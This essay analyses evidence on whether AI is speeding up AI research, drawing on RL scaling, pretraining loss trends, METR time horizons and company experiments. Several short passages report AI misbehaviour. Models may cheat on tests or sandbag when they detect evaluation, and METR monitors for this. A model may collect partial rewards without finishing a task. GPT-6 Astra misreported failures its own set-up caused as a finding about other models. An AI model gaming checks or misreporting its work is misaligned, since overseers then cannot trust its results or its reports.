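The model learns little from even a useful attempt, relative to the attempt's length. A yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit of information, and only when success and failure are equally likely. When the model succeeds 1% of the time, an attempt provides 0.08 bits on average. In this set-up an attempt can run to about 14,000 tokens. At a pretraining loss of 1.3 bits per token, ordinary text of that length would contain more than 18,000 bits that the model could not predict. The comparison is crude, because most of the unpredictable information in a text is useless for solving problems, while the reward concerns exactly what the company wants.

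Longer tasks make this worse. An attempt that takes a million tokens still earns a single reward, which applies to every token and so does not show which decision was the mistake. Success also becomes rare. If a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it finishes 12% of 20-step attempts without an error. With 100 steps, only about one in 2,350 groups of 16 attempts would contain a success, and the model would learn nothing from the others.

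Companies can reduce the problem by rewarding intermediate results or by training on shorter pieces of the job. But someone has to design the partial rewards, and a model may learn to collect them without finishing the job. Long tasks also delay the reward. If a task takes a day, the reward for completing it comes only after a day, so each generation of a self-improvement loop that depends on such training takes at least that long.

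### RL compute and its ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) finding out how performance depends on RL compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems that the model solves after RL with compute C, and R₀ is the share it solved at the start. A is the ceiling on R. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, A − R₀, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, the model has made 9% of its possible gain at a tenth of C_mid, 50% at C_mid, 91% at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. A tenfold increase in compute can add 41 percentage points of the possible gain or 8, depending on how far along the curve the run already is.

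To test the curve, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours. The curve they had fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely matched the rest. They also found that the ceiling depends on the recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, whereas many well-known techniques only helped the model reach the same ceiling sooner. Some methods that looked better on a small budget turned out worse on a large one, so RL researchers, like pretraining researchers, can't always rely on small experiments.

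The base model matters more than any of these choices. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey since updated to include these results, a much larger model in the same study matched the small one's performance using a sixth of the RL compute, then surpassed it. Better pretraining therefore makes RL compute more productive.

Each ceiling applies to one model and one kind of problem. A success rate cannot go above 100%, so the curve has to flatten somewhere, and a harder set of problems would start a new curve. The experiments show that gains within a run are predictable, so a company short of compute can stop a poor recipe early, but they don't show how much RL in general can still add.

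In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord tried to estimate how much reinforcement learning (RL) improves reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. He used benchmark results that OpenAI published for its own reasoning models. These models can improve through more RL training or through more inference compute, which lets them think longer each time they are used. Ord found that RL compute typically has to grow 10,000-fold to bring the same gain as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

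Part of the reason may be that RL teaches a model to think for longer, so its attempts lengthen as training goes on. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, total compute grows with the square of that number, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps.

Ord's online essay *How well does RL scale?* compares RL with pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 through GPT-4 took about 100 times more pretraining compute. Earlier estimates suggest that this improves performance about as much as 1,000 times more inference compute, and matching that with RL would take about 1,000,000 times more RL compute. If a company increased its RL compute fivefold each year, one such step would take more than eight years.

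Yet RL brought rapid gains in 2024 and 2025, because companies started with so little RL compute. Khatri and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. From there, a tenfold increase in RL raises total training compute by only a third. The next tenfold increase makes the total about 3.5 times as large, and the one after that about eight times. OpenAI had already used more than ten times as much RL compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1. Epoch AI therefore predicted in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* that RL could keep growing at that pace for little more than a year, after which total training compute would probably resume its earlier growth.

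Ord's figure of a million is much less certain than the general point. It is the product of several rough conversion rates, and the data on RL come from a few models by one company. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* objects that RL has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that RL lets models do some tasks that no amount of extra thinking would have made possible, so the two kinds of compute are not fully interchangeable. If RL had become 100 times as efficient, one GPT-sized step would still take 10,000 times the compute, which would be expensive but achievable over several years.

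### Thirteen base models

*Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), reports the loss of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all 13 models on the same held-out text from its own code. Pachocki proposed loss as a shared measure on which AI companies could base safety standards, and argued that most other techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining.

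The figures are log-perplexities, another name for loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that they are averages over all tokens and use natural logarithms. On this scale, 0.69 equals one bit. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values in Pachocki's post:

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
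| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Level at which OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

Between GPT-4 and the model with a loss of 0.76, the typical probability of the correct token rose only from 40% to 47%. But much of any program is easy to predict, such as a closing bracket or a name that has already appeared, so the improvement is probably concentrated in the few places where the model has to work out what the code should do. In a comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

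According to the same blog post, loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss. OpenAI's models improved greatly over that period, so nearly all of the gain came from what happens after pretraining.

The clearest example comes from *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The leading models have recently gained about 16.6 points a year, so a 22-point gain would take about sixteen months. Lorica attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to RL. Some of it also came from letting o3 think for longer, though RL taught it to use that time.

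Open models provide a broader check, because outsiders can measure their loss. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, November 2026) compared 19 reasoning models released over 18 months. Among models with equal base loss, the ECI score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open models as a group improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss, such as better RL or longer thinking. Ivanov is unsure whether the same share holds for the leading closed models. For OpenAI's models before 2026, the share must have been much higher.

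RL also sped up progress. In late 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the ECI scores of OpenAI's models began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Anthropic's scores showed a similar acceleration only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suspects that both companies got the same speed-up from RL at different times. If so, large-scale RL doubles each company's rate of improvement once, and the rate need not keep doubling.

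### Why loss fell faster in 2026

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's pretraining loss over time. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten.

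If compute grows steadily, a scaling law predicts the opposite, that loss will fall more slowly over time. For loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute has to grow at least seven times as fast. If OpenAI's effective compute for pretraining grew threefold a year before the break, it would have had to grow about 2,200-fold a year afterwards, which is not believable. If it grew only 1.5-fold a year before the break, 17-fold annual growth afterwards would be enough. So if the measurements are sound, OpenAI's pretraining must have barely improved before 2026.

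The null hypothesis to beat, according to gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problems and released the accumulated gains all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, which became GPT-5.5, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On the launch call in April, Pachocki called the previous two years "surprisingly slow", according to the newsletter Natural20 (2026). gw estimates that five to six months separated Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2, enough time for one of the largest training runs, which usually take three or four months. While pretraining was stalled, OpenAI could also get more from reinforcement learning, whose early gains took little compute.

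The record supports this account. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had about the same loss as GPT-5.5 more than a year later. The first months of the steep decline therefore returned OpenAI's main models to a loss it had already reached with a larger model. GPT-4's loss was also 0.08 lower than GPT-3.5's, a bigger drop than METR's fitted line shows over the three years before the break. The slow early slope is therefore an average of one large drop and a long plateau.

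AI could instead explain the break, and there is some evidence of this for Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a METR investigation which found that the company's capability index had risen about twice as fast over the past year and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace continued. The timing fits less well at OpenAI. A base model released in February 2026 must have finished pretraining before then, so most of the research behind it dates from 2025, when AI systems were less useful to researchers. OpenAI's heavy internal use of coding agents came mostly later, in the first half of 2026, so AI may have contributed more to GPT-6.2 than to the break. Pachocki also wrote that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027, which suggests that it had not yet happened.

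Measurement problems could account for some of the curve's shape. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. The new one has a larger vocabulary and tends to split the same text into fewer tokens, each harder to predict. If it used 10% fewer tokens, an equally good model's loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. Without a correction, this change could have hidden real progress by making the early part of the curve look too flat. It would not explain the steep fall among later models that share the newer tokenizer.

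Ord has also objected that OpenAI measures loss on code, which has made up a growing share of the training text. A model that reads more code will predict code better without necessarily becoming more intelligent. Ivanov's results weaken this objection, because the open models showed much the same pattern on code, web pages and miscellaneous text. But that analysis compared loss with capability, so it cannot show whether OpenAI's curve would bend as sharply on ordinary prose. The held-out sample is also small, and a two-line fit to 13 or fewer models could easily be affected by chance.

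Kaplan published Anthropic's loss record on 4 December 2026. According to METR, as summarised by Techkoll, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because it had kept falling before. The companies use different text, so their loss levels are not comparable, but the shapes of their curves are. Anthropic had no long plateau and shows a smaller acceleration, as one would expect if most of OpenAI's acceleration was catching up. Anthropic's acceleration may be a better guide to what AI adds to pretraining research, though more chips could also have produced it.

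A graph of loss against training compute would help separate these causes, and Raschka has asked OpenAI for one. The points would stay near the old curve if loss fell because of larger runs, and drop below it if loss fell because of better methods. The graph would not show whether people or AI had found those methods.

The explanation matters for forecasts. A drop from 0.76 to 0.69, the middle of the range in which OpenAI expects transformative capabilities, would take about five months at the recent slope and more than three years at the earlier one. At the average slope of METR's two lines, nearly 0.05 a year over four years, it would take about a year and a half. If the gains of 2026 were mostly a backlog, the average is the better guide. If the decline stayed as steep through 2027, after the backlog had gone, that would be much stronger evidence for AI-driven research.

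### Faster loss, steady scores

The capability indices show no matching break in early 2026. Techkoll describes a METR research note of 5 December in which Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich try to explain why. They would have expected both the ECI and METR's own capability index, the MCI, to rise faster, since loss probably reflects at least some aspects of intelligence.

Their proposed explanation is that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how well they use many tokens of output to work through a problem. Loss measures only the first ability. Pachocki notes that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity. Both abilities raise a model's score on the indices, because models can write as much as they need. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's models got much better at using long chains of thought while their loss stayed nearly flat,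 and in 2026 their loss began to fall quickly. The scores could rise steadily throughout if gains in one ability slowed as gains in the other picked up.

The note is a hypothesis, and METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports. But it fits Kaplan's view that large-scale RL greatly improved capability while barely changing loss. It also shows why a sevenfold acceleration in loss need not mean that AI progress has sped up sevenfold. Forecasts that start from the ECI would hardly change. A forecast based on loss alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025, and might now overstate the progress since then.

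Alternatively, the indices could be slow to reflect improvements that benchmarks don't test well, such as broader knowledge or better judgement on unfamiliar problems. The fall in loss would then be an early sign of gains that appear later, once RL has built on the new base models.

### Will companies run out of tasks?

RL needs a steady supply of problems that the model can solve only some of the time. Khatri and colleagues trained on about 53,000 mathematics problems, and using more compute meant repeating the same ones. As a model improves, more of those problems become too easy to teach it anything. New tasks have to be harder, which in programming or research usually means longer. These tasks take experts more time to write, and each attempt uses more compute.

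Several things ease this limit. Companies can turn existing software into tasks by removing a feature and using the old tests to check whether a model has restored it. Proof checkers can mark any number of formal mathematics problems, and an AI system can write new ones. A problem that one model has mastered is still useful for training the next from scratch. The performance ceiling on a fixed set of tasks can also rise. Khatri and colleagues raised theirs from 0.52 to 0.61 by changing numerical precision. Forethought's earlier conclusion, that data shortages would slow the loop without stopping it, seems reasonable for mathematics and programming.

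AI research has an advantage here because a computer can score many of its results automatically, for example by measuring whether a change to a training recipe lowers the loss or shortens the run. But such tasks are scarce because attempting them takes so much compute. If each attempt at a task requires an experiment of 8 GPU-hours, attempting 1,000 tasks 16 times each takes 128,000 GPU-hours, more than the longest run in Khatri and colleagues' study. That total excludes the compute for the model's own thinking, and more realistic experiments would take far more GPU-hours. Training an AI system to do research therefore uses the same scarce chips as the research itself.

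### From checkable tasks to research judgement

No program can immediately grade research taste, for example by checking whether someone was right to spend a month on a surprising result. RL would help recursive self-improvement much more if training on checkable tasks also improved this kind of judgement.

Skills carry over to new problems to some extent. When Khatri and colleagues trained models on their collection of mathematics problems, the models also improved steadily on the 2024 AIME, an American competition exam. This result covers only mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 covers a wider range of tasks, since the ECI combines many benchmarks. But most benchmarks are marked automatically, which makes them resemble the tasks that companies train on, so the index may overstate how far the gains extend.

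Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that gains from reinforcement learning (RL) did not seem to extend very far on WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures around the time that reasoning models appeared. The index built from WeirdML V2 showed none, and a single straight line fitted it best. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that Epoch AI suggests recent RL has not focused on. WeirdML is closer to AI research than most tests, so this is a reason to doubt that general RL gains translate directly into research ability. But it is one benchmark, and its tight restrictions may hold back abilities that an agent with tools could use.

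Some judgements can be checked after a delay. A company that has run thousands of experiments can train a model to predict each result from the plan alone, rewarding it for correct predictions. The results already exist, so the training needs no new experiments. This would teach the model to judge ideas similar to those the company has tried. It would help less with unfamiliar ideas, because the company has no comparable results.

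If RL does not carry over well, better judgement would have to come largely from pretraining, which learns from all kinds of text, whether or not anyone can grade it. The fall in loss during 2026 would then matter more for RSI than the steady capability scores suggest. But published text is a poor record of how researchers choose what to do, because papers describe the experiments that worked and seldom mention rejected ideas or why they were rejected. The leading companies have better records in their internal discussions and abandoned projects, but these cover only the few years they have done this work.

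## Controlled tests of AI doing AI research

In a controlled test, researchers fix the task and the scoring before an AI system starts work. AI systems now match or beat skilled people on many research tasks that a computer can score. They do worse when they also have to choose the problem or decide what a result means.

### Measuring tasks in human hours

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it, by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is:

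P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^s)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and s sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If s is 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon completes 91% of one-hour tasks and 9% of hundred-hour tasks. Its success rate is 80% or higher only on tasks of two and a half hours or less.

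Measured horizons have grown from minutes to more than a day of work:

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 4 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | early 2025 | about 1 hour |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| Best public models, on new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours |

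The last row comes from METR's November update. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase a year, compared with about 3.3-fold under the older trend of doubling every seven months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

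### Why the horizon is getting harder to measure

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, most of which took people eight hours or less. In January, METR (2026) expanded it to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Within weeks, the best models had nearly saturated the larger suite too, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

When a model succeeds at almost everything, only a handful of tasks show where its limit lies. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range equal to about 13 months of progress at the current trend. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR often had to guess how long a person would need for the longest tasks. In January, Cotra had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, but decided in March that this was much too low because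 Opus 4.6 had jumped so far ahead. The November result, on different tasks, was close to the January forecast.

The choice of statistical method matters less, though its effect is growing. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and of older models' by less. At the current trend, a 20% reduction equals only five weeks of progress.

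The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models moved through most of this range in 2024, so the trend may exaggerate their progress that year. This effect doesn't explain the growth since then, because difficulty rises steadily with human time beyond 30 minutes.

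Models can usually tell when someone is testing them, and a capable model might cheat to get a better score or deliberately do badly. METR now runs automated monitors to catch both.

The update also included tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, describes two examples. METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, but measuring this progress is slow because experts have to read and grade every attempt.

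### A small training program, 52 times as fast

Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. This engineering task is one of the tests closest to the actual work of AI companies. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again, and every version must pass the same correctness checks.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic says a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

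The comparison between models is sound, because they all started from the same code. The comparison with people covers at most one working day, so it doesn't show what an expert could achieve in a month. Anthropic also warns against reading the figure of 52 as a speed-up of real training, because it depends on how wasteful the starting code was. A program can become 52 times as fast only if at least 98% of its running time was avoidable. If a company's main training code already runs at half the maximum speed its chips allow, even a perfect engineer could only double its speed.

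This skill is still directly relevant to the compute limit. Research code is often written in a hurry for one experiment and may waste a lot of compute. Removing that waste would free chips for more experiments.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's data centres

Google DeepMind measured how much AI could improve code that engineers had already tuned for years. Its AlphaEvolve system, described in May 2025, uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. Another program runs and scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. Engineers have to supply the scoring program, so the method works only where a computer can measure success.

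AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%. This shortened the whole training run by only 1%, as the calculation probably took up about a twentieth of the run. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in a forthcoming version of Google's TPU.

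This was an early closed loop, since AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini and its discovery made Gemini more efficient to train. But the gain from one turn of the loop was small. If software efficiency triples each year, a 1% saving is about three days' progress. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each turn took months. Small percentages are still valuable on a very large stock of chips, since saving 0.7% of a million chips avoids the need to buy 7,000.

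Google has since offered AlphaEvolve to cloud customers, and general-purpose agents now do the same kind of search. The models in Anthropic's speed test choose what to try and when to measure it without a special evolutionary system, but they still depend on a score that someone else has defined.

### Agents on a supervision problem

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its agents a less tightly defined task, an open problem in AI safety. The problem is how people can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, which they may one day have to do. Researchers study a small-scale version of it by training a strong model on a weaker model's answers and testing whether the strong model can outperform the weaker one.

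The score is the share of the gap that the method closes between the weak model's own performance and the strong model's performance when it trains on correct answers. If those figures were 60% and 80%, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would close half of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week, while Anthropic's agents recovered 97%. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and shared what they found with other agents working in parallel. They worked for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute, or about $22 per agent-hour.

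Two people working normal hours for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of the agents' total. That difference is part of what matters for RSI, because a company can add agents far more easily than researchers. But the result doesn't show that one agent is better than one researcher, or that the people would have stayed at 23% if they had worked ten times as long.

A larger weakness is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The agents could try many ideas against the same score, and some of the improvements may have depended on the particular small models they were using. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which Anthropic describes as their only meaningful role. The agents could not have tried so many ideas for $18,000 if every test had required a large training run.

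### 129 research detours

Anthropic also tested a small part of research judgement, choosing what to do next. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude to investigate an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. In 129 of these sessions, it found a moment where the researcher went in an unhelpful direction before returning to a better one.

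Anthropic then showed Claude models only the work up to that moment and asked each for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the first model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better. Suggestions from Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, were judged better 51% of the time. For Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, the figure was 64%.

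With 129 cases, chance could move each figure by four or five percentage points, so 51% is indistinguishable from a coin toss, but 64% is clearly better. The improvement between models is probably also real.

The comparison with people is biased because Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Similarly, a much weaker chess player would often find a better move in positions where a grandmaster had blundered, but would still lose the match. Anthropic acknowledges that its test is not a like-for-like comparison. As a check, it ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

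Together, the two results give a rough idea of how far Claude would have to improve. Suppose that Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time at detours and 20% at strong moves, and that every research decision is one or the other. It would then beat researchers overall only if more than two-thirds of their decisions were detours, which seems unlikely for competent people. The second set is also biased, but against the model, because Anthropic chose moments when the researcher had done well. A random sample of decisions would give a much better comparison.

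The judging also has weaknesses. The judge had information about what followed from the researcher's choice, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion, which might also have led to a detour. A Claude model might also be biased towards suggestions from another Claude model. The 20% result shows that it didn't always favour them, but a smaller bias could still have raised both figures.

### Developers with and without AI

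A METR trial instead measured whether AI made people faster at their ordinary work. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the summary. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks in mature open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

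Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions and spent time checking and correcting the rest.

The trial ran from February to June 2025, when the best AI models had time horizons of an hour or two, so the slowdown it measured is out of date. The developers' mistake about their own speed is still relevant, because much of the evidence from inside AI companies comes from asking staff how much faster they have become.

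METR began a second trial in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and newly recruited developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Some who took part withheld the tasks on which they expected AI to help most. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but doesn't affect the rest. AI then saves a quarter of the developer's time, but if the developer submits only the unaffected tasks, the trial will find no saving.

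Developers had also started to run several agents at once on different tasks, so the time each task took was a poor measure of how much a person got done in a day. METR thinks newer models speed developers up materially, but it no longer trusts this kind of trial to measure by how much. A randomised trial needs people who are willing to work without AI, and fewer people are willing as AI becomes more useful.

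### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested whether models could do its staff's jobs. In February, its researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his own tasks, and it failed all of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger test from October, with tasks that the staff do regularly, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. The models had to gather the context and use the tools themselves. Epoch AI graded their work against the requirements it sets for its employees.

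The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. Hong and colleagues warn that 65% doesn't mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the job, because the models may have met mainly the easier requirements. The models could suggest promising research directions, for example, but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

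In one case, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as an important finding about the models, when its own set-up had caused them. Such a mistake would matter more in a company where compute is scarce, because the wasted runs use up chip time and further experiments based on the false finding would use up more.

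Epoch AI repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models matched a contractor's standard at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which is a reason to be careful with tests like Anthropic's, where one Claude model judges another.

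A model can fail every task while doing most of each one well. If a task has ten requirements and a model has an independent 82% chance of meeting each, it will meet all ten only 14% of the time. With twenty requirements, the figure drops to 2%. A small improvement in reliability can therefore suddenly increase the number of tasks a model can take over. Epoch AI has already removed a simple chart-making task from the October test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

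The test covers only a few tasks, all at Epoch AI, a research group whose work differs from an AI company's. Epoch AI's staff both set the standard and do the jobs being tested, but they have good reason to grade honestly because they would bear the consequences of handing over a task too early.

### Checkable tasks and whole jobs

These results are consistent once research is divided into steps. AI is strongest at steps where someone has chosen the goal and a computer can score each attempt. An agent can then try hundreds of things and keep whatever works, and its mistakes do little harm because the scores reveal them. Anthropic's speed test, AlphaEvolve's searches, the supervision problem and CORE-Bench all meet these conditions. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and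 had saturated the test fifteen months later.

There is no such score for choosing a problem or for deciding whether a surprising result is a discovery or a fault in the set-up. An agent that makes the wrong decision gets no signal to try again. People did better than AI on METR's test-design task, Epoch AI's research tasks and Anthropic's 127 strong moves, all of which depend on such decisions.

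Yet automatic checks can miss much of what makes work acceptable. METR found that many solutions that pass SWE-bench, a standard test of fixing real bugs, are not good enough for a project to adopt. A solution may fix the bug but ignore the project's conventions or be hard to maintain. The developers in METR's first trial knew their projects' unwritten standards well, which helps explain why they rejected so many suggestions.

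Judgement does not explain the whole difference, either. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of agents on its own work. Agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and completed 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs OpenAI's models. These coding tasks are engineering, and a computer can check much of the work. The difficulty may be the size and complexity of the existing code, which an agent has to understand before it can safely change anything.

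A 46% success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies a horizon of a few hours at most, far below METR's 27 hours. This gap is central to Naam's (2026) argument, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, against forecasts that rely on METR's chart. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's.

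Much of this gap could arise because METR's human times come largely from people who are new to the task, whereas a company's times are based on its own staff's experience. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in a code base as the people who maintained it. A job that takes an OpenAI engineer two hours might therefore count as 10 to 36 hours on METR's scale. Like the contractors, AI agents start each task with little knowledge of the project.

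That would explain a constant gap, which matters less than it seems because a 33-fold difference is only about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate. Naam's more serious point is that the gap has widened. Between June and October 2026, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short time, and the tasks people give to agents may have become harder as the agents improved. But if the gap keeps widening, progress on self-contained tasks will be a poor guide to how soon AI can do a researcher's job.

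How much AI's lack of research judgement slows recursive self-improvement depends on where AI progress comes from. Anthropic argues that it rarely comes from sudden insights. Ideas as important as the Transformer arrive years apart, and in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. AI already does much of that well. Even if AI never acquired good research taste, each researcher could direct far more work than before.

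The history of pretraining partly contradicts this. Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed that history and attributed most of the gain in efficiency to two ideas. Small improvements may take up most of a researcher's time and still provide little of the progress. But many people had to test, repair and scale up those two ideas before they were useful. AI that speeds up this work would let researchers find out sooner which ideas are worth scaling.

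## Company records: is AI already speeding up AI progress?

To tell whether a company's next model arrives sooner because its researchers work with AI, we need records of how fast its models have been improving and what its staff do with AI. Controlled tests can't settle this, and companies keep most of these records private. The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, which let METR examine internal data between August and October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was now the main reason. Outsiders can roughly check the estimate of speed but hardly the explanation.

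Discussions of these records often confuse two quantities. Labour uplift is how many times faster researchers do their own work with AI. The AI-attributable pace is how many times faster overall AI progress is because AI helps with the research. If progress also depends on compute, the pace is lower than the uplift, because faster researchers still have to wait for chips.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

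METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks on the assessment and interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. They also studied data on training compute, headcount and AI use, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR's own list of its evidence, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), adds metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning, Anthropic's analyses of its own speed-up, and forecasts for a future model.

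METR worked from documents and interviews and did not try the unreleased models itself. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the dates when each model became available to most Anthropic employees as especially useful. They let METR put unreleased models on the same timeline as public ones. A model may help build its successor for months before customers see it, or without customers ever seeing it.

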